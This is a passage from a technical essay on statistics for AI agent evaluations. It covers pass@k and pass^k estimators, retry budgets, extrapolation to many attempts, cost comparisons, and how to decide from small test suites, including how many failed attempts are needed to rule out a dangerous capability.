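| Successes in 10 attempts | Number of tasks | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 100% | 100% |
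| 9 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 78% | 0% |
| Average over tasks | 10 | 98% | 80% |

The agent is much more reliable than the overall rate suggests, because most of its failures are on one task. Retries also help less than they would if the failures were spread evenly across tasks.

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) writes pass@k as 1 minus the average of (1 − p)^k over the distribution of task success rates p, which makes its dependence on the hardest tasks easy to see. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) considers the share of tasks whose success rate is at least some threshold, and proves that pass@k is a weighted average of this share over all thresholds. Low thresholds get more weight as k grows. At k = 20, half the weight falls on thresholds below 3.4%. With unlimited attempts, pass@k becomes the share of tasks that the agent has any chance of solving.

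### When k is close to N

Many evaluators record only the k attempts that pass@k requires. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent three attempts at each of 97 data-analysis tasks and defines pass@k as the raw share of tasks with at least one success in k attempts. When k equals N, the number of recorded attempts, the unbiased estimator gives the same share. A task then counts the same whether one attempt succeeded or all of them did.

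Estimates are also unstable when k is slightly smaller than N. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts at a task and the evaluator wants to estimate pass^8. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight attempts is all successes, so the unbiased estimate is 2%. The plug-in estimate is 0.8^8, or 17%. The table shows how much one more or one fewer success would change each estimate.

| Successes in 10 attempts | Unbiased pass^8 | Plug-in pass^8 |
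|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 6% |
| 8 | 2% | 17% |
| 9 | 20% | 43% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

If the true success rate is 80%, the true pass^8 is 17%. The unbiased estimator gives 0% or 2% in 62% of studies and 100% in 11%, but its average across studies is correct. The plug-in estimates look smoother but average 29%. For a single task, neither estimator is useful, because the typical (root-mean-square) error is about 30 percentage points with the unbiased estimator and 31 with the plug-in. The unbiased estimator is the better choice for a suite, because random errors average out over many tasks but the plug-in's 12-point bias does not.

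The earlier advice to spend a fixed budget on new tasks with one attempt each is right for estimating the single-attempt rate. But estimating pass^8 without further assumptions takes at least eight attempts per task, and preferably many more.

### Exact variance and misleading zeros

Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of both estimators for a single task. For pass^k, it is

Σ w_r · p^(2k − r) − p^(2k),

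where w_r is the probability that two randomly chosen groups of k recorded attempts have exactly r attempts in common, and the sum runs from r = 0 to k. Two such groups contain 2k − r different attempts, which all succeed with probability p^(2k − r). The more the groups overlap, the less averaging over them helps. When k = 8 and N = 10, any two groups share at least six attempts. With p = 0.8 the standard error is 30 points, and with 20 attempts instead of 10 it would be 18. Replacing p with 1 − p gives the variance for pass@k.

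The formula is exact only at the true p, but an evaluator has to substitute c/N. If every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, the estimated standard error is then zero, which is the same flaw as in the Wald interval. Ten successes in ten attempts give a pass^8 of 100% with a standard error of zero. Yet the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is 74.1%, and an agent with that rate has a pass^8 of only 9%. Likewise, ten failures give a pass@8 of 0%, but the true value could be as high as 91%.

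For generalized accuracy, the evaluator can again use the clustered standard error, with each task's pass@k or pass^k in place of its success rate. In the invented log, the standard error is 11 points for pass^5 and 2 points for pass@5. The 2-point figure understates the uncertainty, because nine of the ten tasks have a pass@5 of 100%. At k = 10, every task has a pass@k of 100%, so the standard error is zero. The evaluator can better summarize this result as ten successes in ten tasks, which gives a lower bound of 74.1% for pass@10 on new tasks.

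### Thinkingbox

A large agent benchmark shows how much these metrics can differ. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of the 507 tasks in Thinkingbox. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and changes business records, for example to refund an order or update an insurance claim. Automatic checks then compare the final database with the expected one.

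The paper uses the unbiased estimator for pass@k but says it uses the plug-in for pass^k, because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes and so does little to separate models on hard tasks. Since k and N are both 20 here, the unbiased estimate of pass^20 is the share of tasks that a model passed every time. The last column below gives this share, calculated from the counts the paper publishes.

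| Model | Single attempt | At least one of 20 | All 20, as published | All 20, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 10.9% | 7.5% |
| Grok-4.3 | 14.4% | 46.0% | 0.7% | 0% |

Grok-4.3 didn't pass any task on all 20 attempts, but its published pass^20 is above zero because the plug-in estimator is biased upward. For GPT-5.4, the plug-in estimate is more than five points higher than the unbiased one. With 507 tasks, the unbiased estimate has a standard error of only about two points, so the evaluators had little need for a biased one, at least for the stronger models.

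The row for Claude Opus 5 seems to use a different formula from the others. Its published figure is exactly 241 of 507, the share of tasks it always passed. The plug-in estimator would add 0.36 of a task for every task with 19 successes and smaller amounts for tasks with fewer. Opus had mixed results on 160 tasks and succeeded in about 60% of its attempts at them, so the plug-in figure would almost certainly be higher than the published one. Opus's published lead over GPT-6 Astra is 0.6 points, but it grows to 2.0 points when the unbiased estimator is used for both models.

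These corrections don't change the main finding. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are about equally good on a single attempt, but Opus has nearly twice as many tasks that it passes in every attempt and more than twice as many that it fails in every attempt (106 against 45). Kimi-K3 solves the most tasks at least once, but it is far less consistent than GPT-6 Astra, which has almost the same single-attempt rate.

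Li, Ko and colleagues count system errors, such as a failed call to a model's server, as failed attempts, which can lower pass^20 much more than pass@20. If such errors spoiled 1% of attempts, a perfect agent would have a pass^20 of 82%, while its pass@20 would stay at almost 100%. Some of the measured unreliability may therefore come from the infrastructure.

### A gain that disappears at twenty attempts

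The same benchmark includes Qwen3.8-27B before and after Li, Ko and colleagues fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning on separate tasks of the same kind. Its single-attempt success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions task by task and found that the observed success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. At k = 5 the difference in pass@k was no longer statistically significant, and at k = 20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable on that measure. The estimates of pass^k improved more clearly.

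Milletarì and Kundu conclude that training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. The results fit this explanation, but pass@20 is also a poor measure of improvement here. The original model already solved 89% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts, so it could gain at most 11 percentage points. Raising the success rate on a task from 30% to 40% also raises its pass@20 by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

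*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256, and recommends reporting the whole curve from k = 1 to k = 256. That is good advice, but the paper draws exactly 256 answers per problem, so at k = 256 each problem again counts only as solved or unsolved, and one lucky answer is enough to count it as solved.

### Should evaluators stop using pass@k?

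Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Pass@k* that they should, at least for ranking models. The paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, grew out of an unstable leaderboard. According to the paper's web page, the researchers ranked 11 models after eight attempts per question, and the order changed when they added a ninth. It had changed again by the sixteenth.

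"Don't Pass@k: A Bayesian Framework for Large Language Model Evaluation" argues that pass@k is noisy when k is close to N (the number of attempts per question), that its uncertainty is hard to calculate, and that it can't handle partial credit. It instead proposes a Bayesian estimate of the single-attempt success rate. Each question gets its own uniform prior, so c successes in N attempts give a posterior mean of (c + 1)/(N + 2), and the score is the average of these means across questions. A simple formula gives the score's posterior standard deviation. The same method covers graded answers, with a weight for each grade.

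Hariri and colleagues prove that, with pass-or-fail results, this score ranks models in the same order as the plain average unless the evaluator uses an informative prior. The method still adds a measure of uncertainty. In simulations, results from an earlier version of a model helped when there were few new attempts, but using 16 earlier attempts per question made the ranking worse once more new attempts were available.

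In their main experiments, Hariri and colleagues measured how many attempts each metric needed to reach a reference ranking of the models and stay there. They ran up to 20 models 80 times on each of four 30-problem mathematics contests. The reference was the ranking by average success over all 80 attempts. With 11 models, the Bayesian score needed an average of 44 attempts on one contest and 27 on another, while the best version of pass@k needed about 70 and 49. On the other two contests, pass@k often failed to reach the reference ranking and stay there within 80 attempts, and on one of them, AIME 2025, the Bayesian score didn't reliably do so either.

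Much of this result depends on the reference ranking, which orders models by single-attempt success. Pass@k is therefore penalized whenever it correctly ranks a model with wider coverage first. On Thinkingbox, for instance, Kimi-K3 scores higher than Claude Opus 5 on pass@20 but lower on pass@1, and no number of attempts should make those rankings agree. A fairer test would compare pass@k with its own ranking after 80 attempts.

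The simulations avoid part of this problem because all the metrics eventually ranked the models in the same order. Hariri and colleagues created 11 artificial models with known success rates on 30 questions, and the Bayesian score found the right order sooner than pass@k did. So if an evaluator cares about single-attempt success, or has reason to think that both metrics rank the models alike, the plain average is more efficient. Even then, models with similar success rates are hard to rank. For two artificial models with true rates of 60.8% and 62.1%, 80 attempts per question gave the right order 84% of the time, and it took about 200 attempts per question to get it right 95% of the time.

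Supporters of pass@k want to measure whether a model can solve a question at all. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) argues that single-attempt scores miss this ability, because a model may fail a hard question once and still be able to solve it. Milletarì and Kundu don't directly address Hariri and colleagues' argument, but they conclude that single-attempt success, coverage with retries and repeated success answer different questions and can't replace one another. This seems right. They add that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model will achieve after further training, so it is weaker evidence of hidden potential than its supporters sometimes suggest. Their exact formula for the variance of pass@k also answers the complaint that there is no formula for its uncertainty.

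The proposed replacement also has a problem on small suites, because its separate uniform prior for each task pulls every estimate towards 50%, and these pulls add up. For the invented log, the posterior mean is 83% with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so an approximate 95% interval runs from 78% to 89% and excludes the observed 90%. Hariri and colleagues also give a rescaled standard deviation to use with the plain average, which here gives 90% with an interval from 83% to 97%. Both intervals apply only to benchmark accuracy. For new tasks of the same kind, the clustered standard error of 7.9 points still applies.

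An evaluator can also keep pass@k and use a posterior to express its uncertainty. Because pass@k and pass^k both rise with p, the limits of an interval for p convert directly into limits for either metric. With a uniform prior, 3 successes in 10 attempts give a 95% credible interval for p of 11% to 61%, and so a pass@5 interval of 44% to 99%. For the agent with 8 successes in 10 attempts, the pass^8 interval is 0.3% to 61%, which includes both the unbiased estimate of 2% and the plug-in estimate of 17%.

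## Comparing results with different or unreported attempt budgets

An agent that solves 90% of tasks with five attempts at each may be less capable than one that solves 70% with a single attempt. Comparing them requires converting both scores to the same attempt budget, and the right conversion depends on what the evaluator counted as an attempt.

### What counts as another attempt

The pass@k formulas assume that every attempt starts fresh, but "five attempts" can also describe procedures that give the agent more help.

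*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sets unusually explicit rules for testing whether agents learn from their failures. An attempt begins when the harness resets the environment to its initial state and ends when the agent succeeds, fails or reaches an interaction limit. In the main experiments, the agent gets up to six attempts at each task and stops at its first success. It can't go back partway through an attempt and try a different action, which would give it extra, uncounted chances. An attempt that leaves no usable record still counts as one of the six.

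The study compares memory-free retry, where the agent keeps nothing from a failed attempt, with methods that let it use the record of what it did and saw. "Solved within six attempts" could describe a result from either kind of method.

Telling an agent only that its last attempt failed can still help it on the next one. Suppose a question has four possible answers and the agent guesses at random. Four independent guesses include the right answer 68% of the time. If the agent learns that each wrong guess was wrong and avoids repeating it, four guesses always include the right answer. Stopping at the first success doesn't give the agent this advantage, provided it starts each attempt without knowing that it failed before.

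An agent can also get feedback from a checker within a single attempt. *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) turned 1,000 research papers into tasks in which an agent tries to improve on the paper's method. The agent may test its work on one set of evaluations any number of times, while another set stays hidden. The leaderboard averages the scores on the two sets, so part of the result comes from evaluations the agent could retry.

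Each retry also gives a faulty checker another chance to accept a wrong answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* shows that these errors limit accuracy no matter how many retries are allowed. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability 30%, and the checker accepts all correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Within five attempts, it will accept an answer on 90% of tasks, but a correct answer on only 73%. With unlimited attempts, the share of tasks with a correct accepted answer levels off at 0.30/(0.30 + 0.07), or 81%.

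Evaluators also differ in how they treat machine faults. Thinkingbox counts them as failures, while other evaluators replace the affected attempts. Replacement is fair if faults are unrelated to how an attempt is going. But machines have more time to crash during long attempts, and stuck agents may run for longer, so replacement may remove more of the attempts that were going to fail. Mistaking real failures for machine faults distorts results more. If an evaluator reruns half of an agent's real failures once, a true success rate of 70% becomes a reported 80.5%.

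### Converting a score to single attempts

Suppose all attempts are fresh and independent, and one success is enough. Let q be the expected share of tasks solved within k attempts, which is pass@k, and let μ be the single-attempt success rate averaged over the same tasks. Then

1 − (1 − q)^(1/k) ≤ μ ≤ q.

The upper end holds because the agent can't solve fewer tasks in k attempts than in the first attempt alone. The two rates are equal if the agent solves each task either every time or never, since it then solves no additional tasks by retrying.

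For the lower end, the agent fails all k attempts at task i with probability (1 − p_i)^k, and the average of these probabilities is 1 − q. As a function of p, (1 − p)^k curves upward, so by Jensen's inequality the average of its values is at least its value at the average:

1 − q ≥ (1 − μ)^k.

Taking the kth root and rearranging gives the lower end. The agent's single-attempt rate reaches it when every task has the same success probability.

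The table shows what a pass@k of 90% implies about the single-attempt rate. The last column replaces the 90% with the Clopper-Pearson limits for q, 55.5% and 99.7%, calculated from the invented result of 9 out of 10.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Single-attempt rate if pass@k is exactly 90% | 95% range after 9 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 55.5% to 99.7% |
| 3 | 54% to 90% | 24% to 99.7% |
| 5 | 37% to 90% | 15% to 99.7% |
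| 10 | 21% to 90% | 8% to 99.7% |
| 30 | 7% to 90% | 3% to 99.7% |
| Not stated | above 0% to 90% | above 0% to 99.7% |

With five attempts per task, the invented result is compatible with single-attempt rates from about 15% to 99.7%. If k is unknown, only the upper limit holds, because the lower limit approaches zero as k grows. "9 of 10 tasks solved, retries not stated" therefore rules out very little except an agent that almost never fails. Even the upper limit assumes that one success was enough for a task to count as solved. If all k attempts had to succeed, the same reasoning puts the single-attempt rate between q and q^(1/k), which is 90% to 98% for k = 5.

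Conversions between similar budgets lose less information. An agent with a pass@5 of 90% has a pass@3 between 75% and 90%. Converting to a single attempt leaves a wider range. One model trained in *ThunderSync* reaches a pass@3 of 74% on SWE-bench Verified, which alone would put its single-attempt rate anywhere from 36% to 74%. The paper also reports pass@1 and pass@5, so its readers don't need the conversion.

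### Where real agents fall in the range

Bai and colleagues recorded success both on the first attempt and within the full budget, so the conversion can be tested against their results. The table uses only memory-free retries. MiniWoB has small web tasks, AlfWorld has household tasks described in text, and HotPotQA has questions that need facts from several documents.

| Test and model | Budget | Solved within budget | Range implied for one attempt | Solved on first attempt |
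|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 | 87.3% | 29% to 87% | 75.5% |
| AlfWorld, GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 74.6% | 20% to 75% | 56.7% |
| HotPotQA, GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 50% | 13% to 50% | 36% |

(On MiniWoB, each new attempt used a fresh example from the same family of tasks, so the family plays the part of the task here.)

All three single-attempt rates lie in the upper half of their range. If every HotPotQA question had a 36% success rate, five attempts would have solved 89% of them, but the actual figure was 50%. The agents often repeated the same failure. In AlfWorld runs that hid the agent's notes on some attempts, about 38% of the attempts without notes exactly repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions, and none of these repeats succeeded.

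A reader who knows roughly how much difficulty varies can narrow the range. If success probabilities follow a beta distribution, the pass@k score and the intraclass correlation (ICC) together determine the single-attempt rate. For a pass@5 of 90%, that rate is 58% with an ICC of 0.3, 71% with 0.5 and 85% with 0.8. Fitting a beta distribution to the first and final rates in each row above gives an ICC of about 0.7, within the 0.5 to 0.8 range found for most agents on Terminal-Bench. With an ICC of 0.7, a pass@5 of 90% would correspond to a single-attempt rate of 81%.

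That is a reasonable best guess for an agent known to have had five fresh attempts. It is much weaker than a measurement, because it uses an ICC from other agents and tasks, assumes a beta distribution and leaves out the sampling error from having only ten tasks.

### Retries that learn

The lower end of the range is valid only if every attempt has the same success probability, which is not true for an agent that learns from failure. For example, suppose each task needs a password that the environment reveals only after a failed attempt, so the agent always fails the first attempt and succeeds on the second. Its success rate within two attempts is 100%, so the formula gives a single-attempt rate of 100% when the true rate is zero.

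If the agent learns from earlier attempts, knowing k still gives no lower bound. The upper bound still holds because the budget includes the first attempt, when the agent has nothing to remember yet.

Learning between attempts also makes results with the same k hard to compare. Bai and colleagues gave every method the same first attempts and let the methods differ only after a failure. One method, Reflexion, has the agent write a note about why it failed and read it before trying again. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Reflexion raised GPT-5.4 nano's success within six attempts from 39% to 55%, a gain with a 95% interval of 8 to 25 points. GLM-4.7-FlashX reached 46% with Reflexion and 50% with memory-free retry, a difference of four goals out of 100 that could easily be noise. However, another memory method lowered that model's success to 39%, and the interval for that drop excludes zero.

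Notes about past failures can keep an agent pursuing the wrong approach. In one WebShop example, the agent with notes failed all six attempts, while an agent retrying without memory explored a different product and succeeded on its second attempt. An evaluator can't correct for memory by subtracting a typical benefit, because memory can help or hurt depending on the model.

### The best of several whole-suite runs

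An evaluator can also run the entire suite several times with one attempt per task and publish the best run. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance on each of ten tasks. It solves at least nine of them in

10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ = 14.9%

of single runs. The chance that at least one of five runs reaches nine is 1 − (1 − 0.149)⁵, or 55%. Over half of all best-of-five reports for this agent would show 90% or more, and the average report would show 86%.

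For a given average success rate, selecting the best run raises the score most when all tasks are equally difficult. If the agent always solves seven tasks and never solves the other three, every run scores 7 of 10, so selection doesn't raise the score.

Picking the best of five runs raises the expected score by about 1.16 standard deviations when run scores are roughly normal. For the SWE-bench agents described earlier, whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs on 500 tasks, the increase is less than two points and does little harm. On ten tasks with the same within-task variance, the increase is about 12 points, which can determine the headline result.

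If the evaluator states the number of runs, a reader can allow for the selection of the best one. Suppose the best of five runs solved 9 of 10 tasks. The lower limit is then the success rate at which the best of five runs would solve at least nine tasks with a probability of 2.5%, which is 45.6% rather than the 55.5% for a single run. If a task instead counts as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, the limit falls to 15%, because the successes can come from different runs.

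Selection can also happen across prompts, settings or saved versions of a model. *ThunderSync* avoids one form of it by always scoring the latest version completed within the training budget, even if an earlier one did better. On AlfWorld, Bai and colleagues tested five schedules for showing the agent its own notes. The highest-scoring schedule beat retrying without memory by 7.1 points in success averaged over the six attempts. Their interval for this gain, 0.9 to 13.3 points, accounts for picking the best of the five schedules.

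### Putting a prior on the missing budget

A reader who doesn't know k could assign probabilities to its possible values, such as 50% to one attempt, 20% each to three and five, and 10% to ten. Suppose this reader also assumes that the tasks are equally difficult and has a uniform prior on the single-attempt success rate. If the agent solves 9 of 10 tasks, the expected single-attempt rate is 62%, and the probability that it exceeds 80% is 31%. If the reader knew that k was 1, these figures would be 83% and 68%.

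The table repeats the calculation for readers who are more and less trusting, keeping the other budgets in the same proportions.

| Prior probability that k = 1 | Probability that k = 1 after seeing 9 of 10 | Expected single-attempt rate | Probability that the rate exceeds 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 48% | 7% |
| 50% | 44% | 62% | 31% |
| 90% | 88% | 79% | 60% |

The result barely changes the reader's belief about k, because a strong agent with one attempt and a weaker agent with several can produce the same score. More tasks wouldn't help. If the agent had solved 9,000 of 10,000 tasks, a reader who began at 50% would still end at 44%. A prior on an unreported budget keeps its full influence however large the suite is, unlike a prior on the success rate.

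The calculation makes the reader's assumptions explicit, and data on how often evaluators leave out their attempt budgets could give those assumptions some support. But the calculation shouldn't replace asking the evaluator, who knows the budget.

### Predicting success with more attempts

The reverse problem is estimating the success rate with a hundred or a thousand attempts from the results of only a few. This matters most for safety testing, since a user who wants a model to do something harmful can keep trying.

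The simplest approach fits a straight line to the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k and extends it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticise this method. Points on the curve come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and their variances differ. The line can also run past 100%. They instead fit a beta distribution to the success probabilities, using the number of successes and attempts on each task. With fitted parameters α and β, the prediction is

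pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function.

They also give more attempts to hard tasks, always choosing the next task from those with the fewest successes. For large k, easy tasks hardly matter, because the agent will solve them anyway. The paper's formula for the best allocation implies that tasks with a success rate near 1/(2k), or about 0.5% when k is 100, should get the most attempts.

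Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful requests, with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. They used a small part of each record to predict pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000, and their predictions were closer to the full record than those of two older methods. They had difficulty isolating the benefit of choosing hard tasks on these data, but it was clear in simulations with a few very hard tasks.

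The method needs repeated attempts on at least some tasks. With one attempt per task, the likelihood depends only on the average success rate, so the fit can't distinguish tasks that all have the same success probability from a mix of tasks that the agent always or never solves. A single-attempt rate of 90% would be consistent with a pass@5 anywhere from 90% to 99.999%. Kazdan and colleagues also exclude agents that learn between attempts. Even without such learning, they note that the prediction can converge to the wrong value if the true success probabilities don't follow a beta distribution.

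Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that this problem is more general. If the evaluator knows only how often each number of successes occurs in n attempts, those frequencies do not usually determine pass@k for any k above n, even with unlimited tasks. A small case of one of their constructions makes this concrete:

- In one population of tasks, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
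- In another, half of the tasks have a success probability of 21.1% and half have 78.9%.

In both populations, the agent succeeds on 0, 1, 2 and 3 of three attempts for exactly a quarter of tasks each, so testing more tasks with three attempts each could not tell the populations apart. With 30 attempts, the agent fails every attempt on 3.2% of tasks in the first population and 0.04% in the second. They differ because the first includes some tasks on which the agent almost never succeeds, and three attempts are too few to measure how rare its successes are.

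The ambiguity can be just as large in real data. Singh and Singh used the same kind of 10,000-attempt records for four combinations of model and benchmark. They calculated which failure rates at k = 1,000 would be compatible with 16 attempts per task, assuming unlimited tasks. The highest compatible failure rate was 1.5 times the lowest for one combination and more than 2,600 times the lowest for another. More attempts per task can narrow this range even when more tasks cannot. With 64 attempts per task, the range for the mathematics contest problems narrowed to about 3%.

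They also checked the beta method on these data. On a set of school mathematics problems, it understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85, because nearly all of them came from one very hard problem. Its predicted failure rates for the other three cases were 4.5% to 29% above the top of the plausible range. The beta method can therefore be more accurate than older methods on average but very inaccurate on a benchmark with one unusual task, which is a serious risk when a suite has only ten tasks.

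Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, pool information across tasks to estimate the pass@k curve from few attempts. According to Milletarì and Kundu, Pahan Dewasurendra's *Extrapolation is an assumption* (2026) studies confidence intervals and the limits of what data can determine about pass@k, especially beyond the observed attempt budget. As its title suggests, extrapolating past that budget requires an assumption. Singh and Singh don't reject such forecasts, but they want reports to distinguish between direct measurements, the range of values the data allow, and the predictions of a particular model.

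Jensen's inequality gives bounds even without a model for the task difficulties. If the invented agent had one attempt per task, its pass@5 on new tasks would lie between 55.5% and almost exactly 100%.

### Tokens, money and time

Two agents with the same number of attempts can use very different amounts of computation. Forty attempts capped at 2.5 million tokens each have the same total token limit as one attempt capped at 100 million, and AISI has used both caps in its cyber tests. On the 77-task terminal suite described earlier, a single pass with GPT-6-astra costs as much as about 107 passes with the cheapest model. A buyer might reasonably compare the cheapest model's pass@100 with GPT-6-astra's pass@1 if a reliable checker can identify the successful attempts.

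Bai and colleagues matched the number of attempts and interactions in their comparisons, but not the number of tokens or model calls. Writing and reading notes takes extra computation, so a method with memory that performs better at six attempts could perform worse when given the same amount of computation as the alternative.

The budget also doesn't reliably indicate actual use, because agents stop when they succeed. In the MiniWoB runs with memory-free retry, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made about 1.9 of six possible attempts per task, compared with about 3.9 on the harder WebShop tasks. Lu and colleagues' task-building agents could use up to 70 GPU-hours per paper, but the median paper took 0.4.

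For a single task with success probability p, an agent that makes up to k fresh attempts and stops when it succeeds makes (1 − (1 − p)^k)/p attempts on average. The hardest tasks in a suite take up much of the spending. In the invented log, the agent always solves seven tasks, solves two 90% of the time and solves one 20% of the time. With one attempt each, it makes 10 attempts and solves 9 tasks on average. With up to five, it makes 12.6 attempts and solves 9.7. At $397 per attempt, about what GPT-6-astra costs on the terminal suite, the retries add roughly $1,000 to the cost of a pass through the suite, and the agent solves two thirds of a task more on average. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of the task, which pass@5 does not measure.

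No single measure of resource use suits every comparison. Token counts are easy to record, but a token from a large model costs more than one from a small model, and different models split the same text differently. Monetary cost puts all models on one scale, but it changes when providers change their prices. Time matters to a waiting user, but it depends on the hardware and on whether attempts run in parallel. Each measure should include the resources used for checking, which can exceed those used for the attempts if a person reviews them all. Milletarì and Kundu recommend reporting retries, tool calls and tokens alongside success, which lets readers apply their own prices.

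A curve of success against budget lets readers compare agents at the budget that matters to them. The horizontal axis can show attempts, tokens, dollars or hours, and the vertical axis shows the share of tasks solved by that point. The agent with the higher curve at a given budget is better at that budget, but curves can cross, as those of Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 do on Thinkingbox. Readers can also fix a level of success and compare how much each method used to reach it. *ThunderSync* does this for training compute: its method reached 74% after 121 GPU-hours, while ordinary synchronous training took 234.

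The points on one curve share data, so an unusually lucky attempt can raise every point after it. The curve should end at the largest budget the evaluator tested, and any forecast beyond it should be labeled as a forecast.

Drawing such a curve can require little extra data. If the agent stopped at its first success, the evaluator needs only the number of the attempt that solved each task. Suppose the invented agent had up to five attempts at each of ten tasks and solved six on the first attempt, two on the second and one on the fourth. Its observed success rate would be 60% with one attempt, 80% with two or three and 90% with four or five.

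## Decisions that rest on small-suite results

Whether nine successes in ten tasks is enough evidence depends on the decision. A company that wants an agent to help with paperwork needs to know how often it succeeds on the first attempt. If a developer is worried about its model breaking into computer networks, it needs to know whether the model would succeed even once in as many attempts as an attacker could make.

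A loss function helps turn a test result into a decision by specifying how bad each action would be for each possible true success rate. The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss over the success rates that are still plausible after the test.

### Buying an agent for routine work

Suppose the agent made one attempt at each of ten tasks drawn at random from the buyer's own work, and solved nine. With a uniform prior, the posterior for its true success rate is Beta(10, 2). If the buyer wants a true success rate above 80%, the probability P that this agent qualifies is 68%.

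The buyer can make two mistakes. Let L_buy be the cost of buying an agent that doesn't qualify, and L_decline the cost of turning down one that does. The expected cost of buying is (1 − P) · L_buy, and that of declining is P · L_decline. Buying is the better choice when the first is smaller, which gives

P > L_buy / (L_buy + L_decline).

If a bad purchase costs as much as a missed good one, the buyer needs a probability above 50%, so 68% is enough to go ahead. If a bad purchase costs four times as much, the buyer needs 80%, and 68% is too low. At 68%, the buyer should decline once a bad purchase costs more than about 2.1 times as much as a missed good one. A buyer who insists on 95% is acting as if a bad purchase were 19 times as costly.

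Assigning a single cost to each mistake is crude, because an agent that succeeds 79% of the time is hardly worse than one that succeeds 81% of the time. In routine work, gains and losses usually add up task by task. If each success saves $10 and each failure costs $40 to fix, the agent breaks even at a success rate of 80%. The expected gain per task depends only on the posterior mean, and at 83% it is about $1.67. The width of the interval doesn't affect whether to use the agent, but it does affect whether to test more before deciding.

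Some buyers need an unbroken run of successes, for example because nobody will check the first batch of work. Someone who takes the 90% at face value would put the chance of ten successes in a row at 0.9^10, or 35%. But the true rate is uncertain, so the right figure is the average of p^10 over the posterior. For a run of m tasks under Beta(10, 2), this average is

(10 · 11) / [(10 + m)(11 + m)].

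With m = 10 it is 110/420, or 26%. This kind of calculation, called posterior prediction, also gives a 26% chance that the agent fails three or more of the next ten tasks.

A buyer who has to guarantee customers a minimum success rate should look at the lower end of the confidence interval. If an agent solves 9 of 10 tasks, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its success rate is 61%. To show with the same confidence that the rate exceeds 80%, the agent would have to solve 14 of 14 tasks, or 21 of 22.

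All these figures are for single attempts. If the agent had up to five attempts per task, the same score would be compatible with a single-attempt rate as low as 15%.

### Ruling out a dangerous capability

In a test for a dangerous capability, the upper confidence limit on the success rate matters. Zero successes in ten attempts give a one-sided 95% upper limit of 26%. Excluding a success rate of 20% at the same confidence level takes 14 failures in a row, because a system with that rate would fail 13 times in a row with probability 5.5% and 14 times with probability 4.4%.

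That calculation is about a single attempt, and an attacker may be able to try again. Suppose a misuser can make 20 independent attempts at a task and the evaluator will tolerate a 10% chance that any of them succeeds. The single-attempt rate p must then satisfy

1 − (1 − p)^20 ≤ 0.1, which gives p ≤ 0.53%.

To rule out a per-attempt success rate above 0.0053 with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs n consecutive failed attempts, where (1 − 0.0053)^n ≤ 0.05. With the unrounded rate, the smallest such n is 569. The number of failures required grows in proportion to the number of attempts the attacker has, so it rises to 2,844 for an attacker with 100 attempts.

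Posterior prediction requires fewer failures than the 95% limit. With a uniform prior, a model that has failed ten straight attempts still has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 20. Reducing that chance to 10% takes 179 straight failures, compared with 569 under the 95% limit. The predicted chance averages over all plausible success rates, while the 95% limit allows for the possibility that a more capable model failed every attempt by bad luck.

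The spread of attempts across tasks also matters. If the agent fails all 57 attempts at each of ten tasks, it could still solve up to 26% of similar tasks at least once in 57 attempts. One attempt at each of 569 randomly drawn tasks would support the 10% limit for an average new task, but an attacker who can choose the target will choose an easier one.

Hidden retries make a product look better than it is, since the customer usually gets one attempt and may not notice a failure. When a suite tests for a dangerous capability, leaving out retries is the more serious error. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed the attack on one simulated network in 2 of 10 attempts. That success rate would be too low for an office assistant, but an attacker with 20 tries at that network would have about a 96% chance of at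 least one success, assuming a uniform prior on the success rate per attempt.

This assumes that the attacker can recognise success and can fail without serious consequences. Attackers can usually tell when they have got into a system. On a live network, each attempt can alert the defenders, but failure matters little when the attacker practises on a private copy of the software. The number of attempts allowed in the test should match the situation that worries the evaluator. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a rule of this kind in a test of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals). If the attacker has n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

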